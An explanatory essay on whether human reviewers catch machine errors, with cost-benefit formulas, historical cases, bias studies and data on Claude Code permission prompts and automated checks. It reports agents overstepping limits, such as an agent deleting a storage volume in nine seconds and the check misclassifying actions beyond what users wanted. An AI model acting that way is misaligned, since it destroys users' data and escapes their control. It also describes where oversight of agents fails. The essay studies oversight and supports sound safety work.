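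In practice, the value of keeping an option open may be modest. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty about their value justified preserving more of them. But this uncertainty mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of value right, such as the estimate of what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. For a machine's decisions, too, a careful estimate of the harm from an error will often matter more than a precise figure for option value.

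### Petrov and the *Vincennes*

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He judged that it was false and reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report, but he stopped a serious machine error from going further.

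On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew identified it as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The captain, who had the final say, gave permission to fire about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off.

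The US Navy's investigators concluded that the system had worked and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to misread accurate data. Critics say the displays made the data easy to misread. Altitude appeared as a number on a small separate screen, so the crew had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was rising or falling.

Petrov and the crew of the *Vincennes* both drew on something that wasn't in their machines' data. Petrov doubted a false alarm because it didn't fit his idea of how a nuclear war would begin. The crew disregarded a correct reading because they feared an air attack. They had reason to fear one, since fourteen months earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. People's knowledge of the wider situation is the main reason to involve them,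 but it can also make the decision worse.

Two cases can't establish how often people improve on machines, especially since both are famous for how they ended, and an officer who correctly confirms a correct reading doesn't become famous. Anyone who relies on people to stop enough errors needs to know how often people stop them, which researchers have measured in less dramatic settings, and how often they would have to.

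### When review pays

The necessary rate depends on six quantities:

- q, the probability that the machine's decision is bad
- L, the loss from a bad decision that takes effect
- G, the gain from a good decision that takes effect
- c, the *catch rate*, the share of the machine's bad decisions that the reviewer stops
- f, the *false block rate*, the share of its good decisions that the reviewer stops
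- k, the cost of reviewing one decision

Assume that a blocked decision brings neither gain nor loss. Without review, the average result of a decision is:

(1 − q)G − qL

With review, the share f of the good decisions no longer brings in its gain, the share c of the bad ones no longer does its damage, and every decision costs k to check:

(1 − q)(1 − f)G − q(1 − c)L − k

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves qLc − (1 − q)Gf − k. Review therefore pays when:

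qLc > (1 − q)Gf + k

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents. The right side is the good decisions and time lost because of the reviewer.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the machine is wrong in 5 per cent of cases (q = 0.05), an error costs 1,000, a good decision gains 100, the reviewer wrongly blocks 3 per cent of good decisions (f = 0.03) and each check costs 5. The right side is 0.95 × 100 × 0.03 + 5, or 7.85. The left side is 50 times the catch rate, so the reviewer breaks even by catching 7.85 ÷ 50, or 15.7 per cent, of the machine's errors. This threshold is low because preventing one error saves enough to cover many checks.

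The bar rises quickly if the figures change:

| Change to the example | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.7% |
| Waiting for the reviewer costs another 10 per decision (k = 15) | 35.7% |
| The reviewer blocks a fifth of good decisions (f = 0.2) | 48.0% |
| The machine is wrong in only 1 case in 100 (q = 0.01) | 79.7% |
| Undoing an error cuts the loss to 60 (L = 60) | No rate is high enough |

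As the machine improves, review becomes harder to justify, because the reviewer still has to read every case but finds fewer errors to stop. A check that was worth doing when the agency bought the program may no longer be worth doing three versions later, unless the loss from an error has grown.

When undoing an error cuts the loss to 60, even a perfect reviewer costs 7.85 per decision and prevents only 3 in losses, so the agency should spend its money on the undo facility instead. But the figure of 60 depends on someone noticing the error in time. Suppose an error costs 10 to undo within the undo window, and the full loss of 1,000 stands after that. If people notice 95 per cent of errors within the window, the average loss is about 60. If they notice only half, it is 505, and review is worthwhile again if the reviewer catches more than 31.1 per cent of errors. An undo facility can replace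 a reviewer only if people usually notice errors before the undo window closes.

People don't need to review everything machines do. With the other figures unchanged, even a perfect reviewer is worth having only if an error costs more than 157, which in most offices would exclude the great majority of decisions. This is also the best reply to the objection that nobody could afford to review everything.

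The condition treats ten losses of 1,000 as equal to one loss of 10,000, which may suit a large insurer but not a firm that the larger loss would bankrupt. It also requires G and L to be in the same units. Sunstein argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that it is different in kind from a loss of money, not just that it is large or that they want to keep their options open. He says people value species, friendships and children differently from money, so putting them all on one scale misdescribes what has been lost, though he doesn't claim that a species is infinitely valuable. An official can still use the condition to compare two ways of reviewing decisions about children in care, but not to work out what a wrongly separated family is worth.

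### Reviewers who share the machine's blind spots

A reviewer's general competence may be a poor guide to her catch rate, which depends on the errors this particular machine makes. Suppose that 80 per cent of a benefits program's bad decisions come from wrong income figures supplied by employers, and the other 20 per cent from slips in applying the rules. A clerk who reviews the decisions knows the rules well and stops 70 per cent of the slips. But she sees the same income figures as the program and has no reason to doubt them, so she stops none of the other errors. Her overall catch rate is 14 per cent, just under the break-even rate in the example. A test that included only slips would have put it at 70 per cent.

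Giving the clerk more time with the same file wouldn't help much. A phone call to the claimant might, because she knows what she earned. Petrov was in a better position than the clerk because he could compare the satellite report with ground radar, which used different sensors.

A high catch rate isn't enough either. A reviewer who tossed a coin would stop half of the machine's errors, well above 15.7 per cent, but he would also block half of its good decisions. In the example, he would prevent 25 in losses per decision at a cost of 52.50. Review by anyone who blocks good and bad decisions at the same rate can be worthwhile only if the machine's decisions do more harm than good on average, in which case it would be better to switch the machine off.

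### Someone who answers for the decision

When a court takes a child into care, the parents can ask who decided and why. Someone can give them reasons, defend those reasons on appeal and lose their job if the reasons were indefensible. A program can print an explanation, but it faces no consequences if the explanation is wrong. On this view, a person should make certain decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, because those who suffer from a mistake are owed someone who answers for it.

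Crootof and colleagues list accountability and error correction as separate roles for a person in the loop. Other roles include protecting the dignity of the people affected, justifying the decision, and adding friction to the process. A person may fill one role well and another badly. For example, a senior judge who signs an order after ten minutes with the file can answer for it publicly but may miss mistakes in the data. Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to state which role they have in mind. They also warn of a "MABA-MABA trap" (the initials refer to lists of what men and machines "are better at"), in which policymakers respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a person, as if the strengths of both would add up. Combining the two creates new problems that need their own rules.

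Accountability can easily become scapegoating. An official who approves 200 of a program's decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. When one goes wrong, she is the person who signed it, although the supplier wrote the program and her managers set the pace. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This gives the injured person somebody to blame but protects the people who could have prevented the harm.

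A person can also answer for a decision without approving it beforehand. A lift manufacturer answers for its lifts although no employee approves each journey. The head of an agency could answer in the same way for everything its program does. If accountability requires no more than this, it justifies naming a responsible person with the power to change or stop the machine, but not requiring a person to approve each decision.

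For most decisions, that seems right, but it is less convincing when someone is entitled to have her own case considered. The head of the agency may have chosen a good rule for ten thousand families, but he hasn't thought about this one, and a parent who is about to lose a child can reasonably ask that somebody should. Whether she is owed this is a moral question that no error rate can settle. In practice, whoever considers her case needs the time, information and authority to decide it differently. An official who can't refuse the machine's proposal satisfies neither the parent's moral claim nor the condition for review.

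### When people err more than the machine

The most influential comparison of people and machines on a hard-to-reverse decision concerns bail. After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. In many places, the judge must by law predict what the defendant would do if released. Either kind of mistake is hard to undo, because a released defendant may hurt someone and a jailed one may lose a job or a home.

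Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Judges had released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to appear and 62.7 per cent were arrested again. Strict judges seemed to draw their additional detainees from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than jailing the riskiest defendants first.

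The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. At the same jailing rate, crime by released defendants would have been up to 24.7 per cent lower. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. These are estimates, partly because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, and judges may also have had aims that the algorithm ignored. Even so, the gap is large enough that anyone who assumes the judge is the safer choice should have to justify that assumption.

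The bail study compared judges deciding alone with an algorithm deciding alone. It didn't measure what a judge adds when reviewing the algorithm's decisions. The machine in the earlier example is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. A reviewer who is wrong in 10 per cent, and whose errors are independent of the machine's, would stop 90 per cent of its bad decisions and block 10 per cent of its good ones. She would prevent 45 in losses per decision and cost 14.50, so she is worth having even though she is wrong twice as often as the machine. If she tends to go wrong in the same cases as the machine, most of that benefit disappears. The study is strong evidence against replacing the algorithm with a judge, but weaker evidence against letting a judge stop the algorithm in particular cases. However, a judge who misjudges risk when working alone may well override the algorithm in the wrong cases too.

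Reviewers may also learn to block too much. According to an article from the Minneapolis Fed, people discover lenient mistakes but not harsh ones, because nobody finds out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. This may make decision-makers harsher. A reviewer in the same position has reason to block whenever she is in doubt, which raises the false block rate. In the example, a false block rate of 20 per cent triples the catch rate she needs.

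### When waiting is also irreversible

Many treaties and statutes call for extra caution about irreversible harm. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) turns this into an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle: when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. Human review of a machine's decision fits this description well, with the review time as the premium and the reviewer's findings as the new information.

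But keeping things as they are can also do permanent harm. Sunstein uses climate change to show how this complicates the principle. Emissions are practically irreversible because some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But firms can't recover the money they spend on new equipment to do so, which is a reason to wait until they know more. Reducing the use of fossil fuels might also lead to more nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. He concludes that there are usually "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and that the right answer depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side. He thinks the balance favours action on climate change, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the principle alone.

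The same is true of a machine's decision that is waiting for approval, since an offered kidney deteriorates while the program's recommendation sits in a surgeon's inbox. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes two ways delay can do harm. The benefits of acting often shrink gradually, and sometimes the opportunity to act is lost completely. k can include a gradual loss, as in the table above, but not a lost opportunity, because the reviewer has then in effect blocked the decision without considering it.

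Designers have to choose what a system does when no reviewer responds. The safer default is the outcome that someone could still reverse later, so doing nothing is a good rule only when it keeps more options open than acting does. An agent about to delete a database should wait, since the database will normally still be there tomorrow. A program that has found a matching kidney should alert a second surgeon if the first doesn't answer, because the kidney won't stay usable for long.

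### Decisions too fast for a person

An airbag has to begin inflating within a few hundredths of a second of a crash. Inflation can't be undone if the sensor was wrong, and an unnecessary inflation can cause injuries. Even so, nobody proposes that the driver should approve it. The speed that worried Wiener is the reason for using a machine here, because a driver would respond too late to catch any mistaken inflation and would block every necessary one.

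People still decide in such cases, but they do so earlier, when engineers choose how severe an impact must be before the airbag inflates. The engineers have months to choose and can test their choice on crash dummies, but they can't know the details of the particular crash. Deciding in advance is worthwhile when crashes resemble the tests, but not when the situation is new, as it was for Petrov.

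Software can do some of the reviewing when a decision allows more time than an airbag's few hundredths of a second but less than a judge's hearing takes. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a check that runs before an agent's next action and blocks it if a required detail is missing, if the agent can't confirm something it is relying on, or if nobody has authorised a commitment of that size. The check then asks the user, tries once to verify the fact, or hands the task to a person. In a preliminary trial with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, it blocked between 87.5 and 91 per cent of hazardous actions. Usability in the authorised scenarios was between 75 and 92 per cent.

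If the shortfall in usability consists of false blocks, the worst of these figures are a catch rate of 87.5 per cent and a false block rate of 25 per cent. In the earlier example, such a check would prevent 43.75 in losses per decision but forgo 23.75 by blocking good decisions, which leaves 20 to cover the cost of running it. The researchers wrote the rules and tested them on scenarios, so the rules may perform worse in live systems. The check also covers only the dangers that its designers thought of. It would stop an agent that lacks permission to delete a volume, but PocketOS's agent held a token that allowed the deletion.

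## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

The case for keeping a person in charge depends largely on how many of the machine's errors that person stops. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct measurement of this for Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask its user to approve each command before running it. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

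The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, just below the 15.7 per cent at which review broke even in the earlier example. An automated check, in which an AI model reads each proposed action and blocks the risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Of the 116 commands the check missed, the testers stopped only 6, about 5 per cent. Having these testers review the commands that the check allowed would have raised the overall catch rate to 89.6 per cent.

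Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, and it used this result to justify turning the check on by default for most individual subscribers and small teams. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the harmful commands were blatant, whereas a real agent's mistakes often look like sensible steps. It's hard to say whether these differences raised or lowered the catch rate overall. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

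An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed set of changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A careful user might catch such an error because she knows what she meant, while a tester in an unfamiliar project has much less to go on. The 13.6 per cent is therefore a better estimate of what people catch when they click through prompts than of what an attentive owner of the project could catch.

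### Why people miss errors

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time early in a session and about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is habituation. After many harmless prompts, users learn that reading them is a waste of effort, and by the fiftieth they dismiss them without reading. But Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose where to put the dangerous command, so part of the drop could have another cause. For example, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

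Real users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. A company that relies on its programmers to approve each step may not know that they have stopped doing so.

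The errors are also rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who answers 100 prompts a day meets a dangerous one about every two working weeks, with no warning on the screen. Public officials who review an algorithm's decisions are also short of time, like the one in the earlier example with 200 decisions to approve in a day. Hindi's *Green* (2025), a University of Michigan news item, quotes the information scientist Ben Green as saying they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

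More time helps reviewers only if they can understand what they are reviewing. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes its writer's experience with Claude Code. The writer often couldn't tell what a command would do or why the agent had proposed it. Approving commands soon became annoying, so the writer gave the agent blanket permission for many common ones.

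All of this contributes to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the job itself is often impossible. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening.

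Operators also lose skill when they stop running a process themselves, because they learn by running it. Someone who has spent years monitoring may in effect be a beginner on the day the machine fails, and the failure will take more skill than usual to handle because it was probably caused by unusual conditions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also saw that if a computer has the job because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the person can't check its reasoning as it goes and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

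A study of colonoscopies at Polish centres provides some evidence that doctors lose skill after they start working with AI (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). The centres had introduced a system that points out possible growths, but the study covered only procedures done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted the system and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. If the drop does reflect lost skill, a hospital can't assume that its doctors will remain as good at checking the machine as they were when it arrived.

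### When people and machines do better together

The most comprehensive evidence on combining people with AI is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two conditions in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

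| What the combination is compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone, all experiments | −0.23 |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

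People with an AI did better than people without one, a comparison suppliers like to quote. But a person and an AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. If only the measured outcome mattered, it would have been better to use just that one.

Whether human reviewers correct more errors than they introduce depends a great deal on whether they or the machine were more accurate to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time at different tasks and people made the final choice. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people with the AI 90 per cent. In every 100 pictures, the AI got 27 wrong and the combination 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55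 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In every 100 hotel reviews, they therefore introduced four more errors than they corrected.

The researchers hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the machine, which seems plausible. AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2023, so there are probably fewer tasks now at which people alone still do better. If the hypothesis is right, review would be losing value both because there are fewer errors to stop and because reviewers are less able to tell when to overrule the machine.

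Two common remedies, explaining the AI's answer and showing how confident it was, made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Dividing the work in advance, so that each does only the parts it is good at, may be more promising. However, only three of the experiments tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

A human reviewer might still be worth having for irreversible decisions, even where these figures suggest otherwise. Most of the experiments counted every mistake equally, but a reviewer does well if she wrongly delays ten deletions and stops the one that would have destroyed a company's records. Over 95 per cent of the systems advised a person and let her choose, which is a little different from asking her to approve or refuse an action. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide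 to how well review would work in any particular office.

### Reviewing biased advice

In hiring and lending, a machine's advice can be accurate in the narrow sense and still discriminate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would resist such advice. The participants were 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

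The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other facts, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, either alone or with advice from one of the models, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. The researchers told them which kind of model they had and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

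The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Advice from the fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, and some people overrode it in favour of applicants they already preferred. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the advice 55 per cent of the time, whether or not the model was biased. With two applicants to choose from, tossing a coin would match the advice half the time. The reviewers often disagreed with the model, but no more often when it was discriminating, so they couldn't separate its bad decisions from its good ones.

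Inattention is probably not the only explanation. Participants earned money for picking applicants who performed well, and in the researchers' tests the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, recommends giving reviewers that guidance along with data on their own past decisions. It also recommends monitoring the outcomes of the whole system instead of relying on individuals to spot each unfair case.

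HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants chose three candidates to interview from a group of five, four of whom were equally qualified, first without advice and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices tended to follow the bias in the suggestions. The researchers simulated the suggestions so that they could control the amount of bias, but the experiment doesn't show how recruiters behave when filling real vacancies.

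### Reassurance beforehand, blame afterwards

If reviewers often fail, a rule that requires them could be worse than no rule. Ben Green argues this about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He says that people can't do what these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. When critics object that a risk score is unreliable or biased, the agency can answer that the score is only advice and that an official makes the decision. That answer ends the argument, and the agency keeps using the score without fixing it.

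One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending at sentencing, provided that the score didn't determine the sentence and that the judges received a written warning about its limits. The court relied on judges' discretion as the safeguard, and its ruling didn't depend on evidence that judges who read such a warning give a flawed score less weight. Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its reviewers can do their job, and the public would have a say.

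Officials sometimes catch a machine's errors, so Green's first claim is too strong if it means they never do. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made a risk-scoring program display some wrong scores. The staff who screened the calls didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had just told them. The study shows that an agency could sometimes produce the evidence Green asks for, but it doesn't justify policies that assume review will work.

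After harm occurs, the reviewer can become the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, blamed the operator's distraction. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to address the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

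She was plainly at fault. But Uber had given her the job that Bainbridge said people can't do, watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber could have changed that job. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, relay a warning that in medicine, both clinicians and patients could become scapegoats for failures caused by AI systems whose workings they can't see.

### What an approval rate shows

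Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent Anthropic reported in its earlier article. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The tester study makes that likely, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for it, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless and should be approved.

Suppose that one command in 100 is bad. A careful user who stops 90 per cent of the bad commands and blocks 2 per cent of the good ones approves 97.1 per cent of all commands. A careless user who refuses 3 per cent at random, without reading them, approves 97.0 per cent. The careful user catches thirty times as many errors, but their approval rates are almost the same. If only one command in 1,000 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent, and a supervisor who took a high approval rate as a sign of carelessness would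 wrongly rate that reviewer the worst.

Nobody can tell the two users apart without knowing which commands were bad. The research vendor knew because it had planted them, and an organisation could test its own reviewers the same way, with harmless imitations of the errors it fears most. This works less well where people disagree about the right decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that showing a machine has unduly influenced a reviewer requires some idea of what an uninfluenced reviewer would have decided. Its example is hiring, where a developer may measure fairness with a statistic, while European courts decide what counts as discrimination largely from context. An employer may therefore have no agreed answer to use when scoring the person who reviews the program's shortlist.

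### Fewer and larger things to review

The same users who refuse 3 per cent of single prompts reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval before it starts work. Anthropic says that users tend to most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. That makes sense, because a plan is in ordinary language, arrives once, and concerns what the user wants, which she is better placed to judge than the agent is.

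This is good evidence that people engage with plans, but weaker evidence that they catch errors in them. People may reject a sound plan because they have thought of a better one or had described the job badly. A plan also can't list the steps an agent improvises later. The founder of PocketOS could have carefully read a plan for his agent's routine job and found no mention of deleting a storage volume.

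Users who stop approving each step can still watch and interrupt, and experienced users of Claude Code interrupt somewhat more often than new ones. Anthropic therefore argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder played down the difference, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that its default settings push beginners towards approving each step. Not every interruption catches an error. When Claude sorted a sample of interruptions by cause, 32 per cent supplied missing context or a correction, while 17 per cent came from users who found the agent slow or excessive.

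Software also suits this kind of supervision unusually well, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. In law or medicine, checking the result may take as much expertise as producing it. People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among Anthropic's business customers, 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

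In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that agents need more than a human in the loop. They distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. Auditing comes too late for decisions that nobody can undo. Monitoring works if the harm builds slowly enough for someone to step in, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

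A person or a machine has to approve actions that are hard to reverse before they happen, and an automated check can keep the requests few enough that a person will read them. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check stops 89 per cent of dangerous actions and 0.4 per cent of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic reports from two separate tests. Out of 100,000 actions, it would stop 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only those would have about 489 requests to read, and nearly one in five would be dangerous, so she would have a reason to read each one.

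The other 11 dangerous actions would never reach the reviewer. An organisation that must not miss them could send certain kinds of action, such as deleting a storage volume, to a person regardless of the check's result. That list has to stay short, or she will soon be back to clicking through prompts. She also needs information the machine didn't have, as the hotline staff had, and the freedom to refuse without having to explain to her manager why the work is late.

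## What a counter-productive decision is and why it can go unnoticed

A reviewer can stop a bad decision only if she can tell that it is bad, and with some decisions nobody can tell, even afterwards. A decision is *counter-productive* if an available alternative would probably have served its stated goal better, so the result alone can't show whether it was. For example, a hospital's program might send a patient home, where she recovers in three weeks. The decision looks fine, but it was counter-productive if she would probably have recovered in one week with a short hospital stay.

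Anyone judging whether a decision is counter-productive has to say what alternative they are comparing it with. A program that sorts benefit claims may do better than random sorting but worse than the clerks it replaced.

Any judgement of whether a decision was counter-productive also has to allow for luck. Suppose a firm signs a contract that has a 95 per cent chance of earning $6,000 and a 5 per cent chance of losing $10,000, for an average gain of $5,200. If the contract loses money, the firm would have been better off without it, but signing it was still a good decision. Conversely, an agent that deletes a storage volume without checking the contents has decided badly even if the volume turns out to be empty. A single decision therefore has to be judged by the results someone could reasonably have expected from the information available at the time.

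This makes single decisions hard to score. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decision-making, warns that outcomes measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions. The researchers considered scoring a set of insurance-claim decisions against experts' answers, but concluded that they couldn't produce a credible answer key, partly because experts disagree.

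A decision can also meet its goal but harm other people. A landlord's screening program may find tenants who always pay but leave poorer families with nowhere to live. Or the goal itself may be wrong, as when a helpline uses a program to shorten calls although its callers need answers. Neither decision is counter-productive in the sense used here. Critics of these decisions have to argue about whose interests count or what the organisation should want, whereas critics of a counter-productive decision need only facts, because they can judge the decision by the organisation's own goal.

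### An example: cancelling contracts

A decision rule can be counter-productive even while the figures managers watch are improving. Suppose a firm has 10,000 contracts, of which 500 would fail. A failed contract loses $10,000, a successful one earns $6,000, and a cancelled one neither earns nor loses anything. A machine cancels 1,000 contracts that it classifies as risky, of which 300 would have failed and 700 would have succeeded.

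The cancellations avoid $3 million in losses (300 × $10,000) and give up $4.2 million in earnings (700 × $6,000), so the firm is $1.2 million worse off. But the lost earnings don't appear in the accounts, so the manager sees only that 200 of the remaining 9,000 contracts fail, which is 2.2 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

The machine isn't bad at prediction. The contracts it cancels are six times as likely to fail as the average contract. It is just too ready to cancel. Cancelling a contract pays only if its chance of failure is above 37.5 per cent, the point at which the expected loss equals the expected earnings, and only 30 per cent of the cancelled contracts would have failed. Suppose the firm had told the machine to cancel only the riskiest 400, half of which would have failed:

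| Rule | Contracts kept | Failures among them | Failure rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel nothing | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | $52.0 million |
| Cancel 1,000 | 9,000 | 200 | 2.2% | $50.8 million |
| Cancel the riskiest 400 | 9,600 | 300 | 3.1% | $52.8 million |

A manager who picked the rule with the lowest failure rate would get the only one that makes less money than doing nothing. A rule that cancelled nearly everything would score best on that measure.

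### Single decisions and decision rules

Nobody at the firm could say which of the 1,000 cancellations were mistakes. The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For each case u, there are two possible results: Y_t(u) if the decision applies and Y_c(u) under the alternative. The effect of the decision on that case is the difference:

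Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

We can observe what happened after a decision but not what would have happened under a different one, so any estimate of the decision's effect on a single case depends on assumptions about that unobserved result.

The average effect of a rule is easier to establish, because it equals the difference between two averages:

T = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)

People can estimate each average from different cases. If the firm keeps some of the contracts that the machine would have cancelled, it can use their earnings to estimate what the cancelled ones would have earned. Luck also tends to average out over many cases. In the example, T is −$1,200 per cancelled contract, even though 300 of the cancellations were right.

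The comparison works only if the two groups are alike, which is why researchers prefer to assign cases at random. Here the groups differed because the machine picked out the riskier contracts to cancel. The 9,000 contracts that the firm kept earned about $5,600 each. If the manager assumed that the cancelled ones would have earned as much, he would put the loss at $5.6 million instead of $1.2 million.

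Holland points out that if the effect varies a great deal between cases, the average may be a poor guide to a particular case. A rule that is bad on average may still be right for some kinds of contract, and proof that it is bad on average doesn't show which customers it harmed.

### Nobody sees the alternative

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, named the gap in the firm's records. A label here is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases have one. The New York bail cases are an example, because nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have appeared in court. The released defendants aren't a random sample, so an algorithm's results on them don't show how well it would do on all defendants.

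The obvious repair, assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, fails if the judges knew something that the record leaves out. Suppose 200 young men have identical records. The judges release the 100 whose relatives came to court and jail the rest. Ten of the released men fail to appear, so an algorithm that uses only the records predicts that releasing all 200 would lead to 20 failures. If 40 of the jailed men would have failed to appear, the true number is 50.

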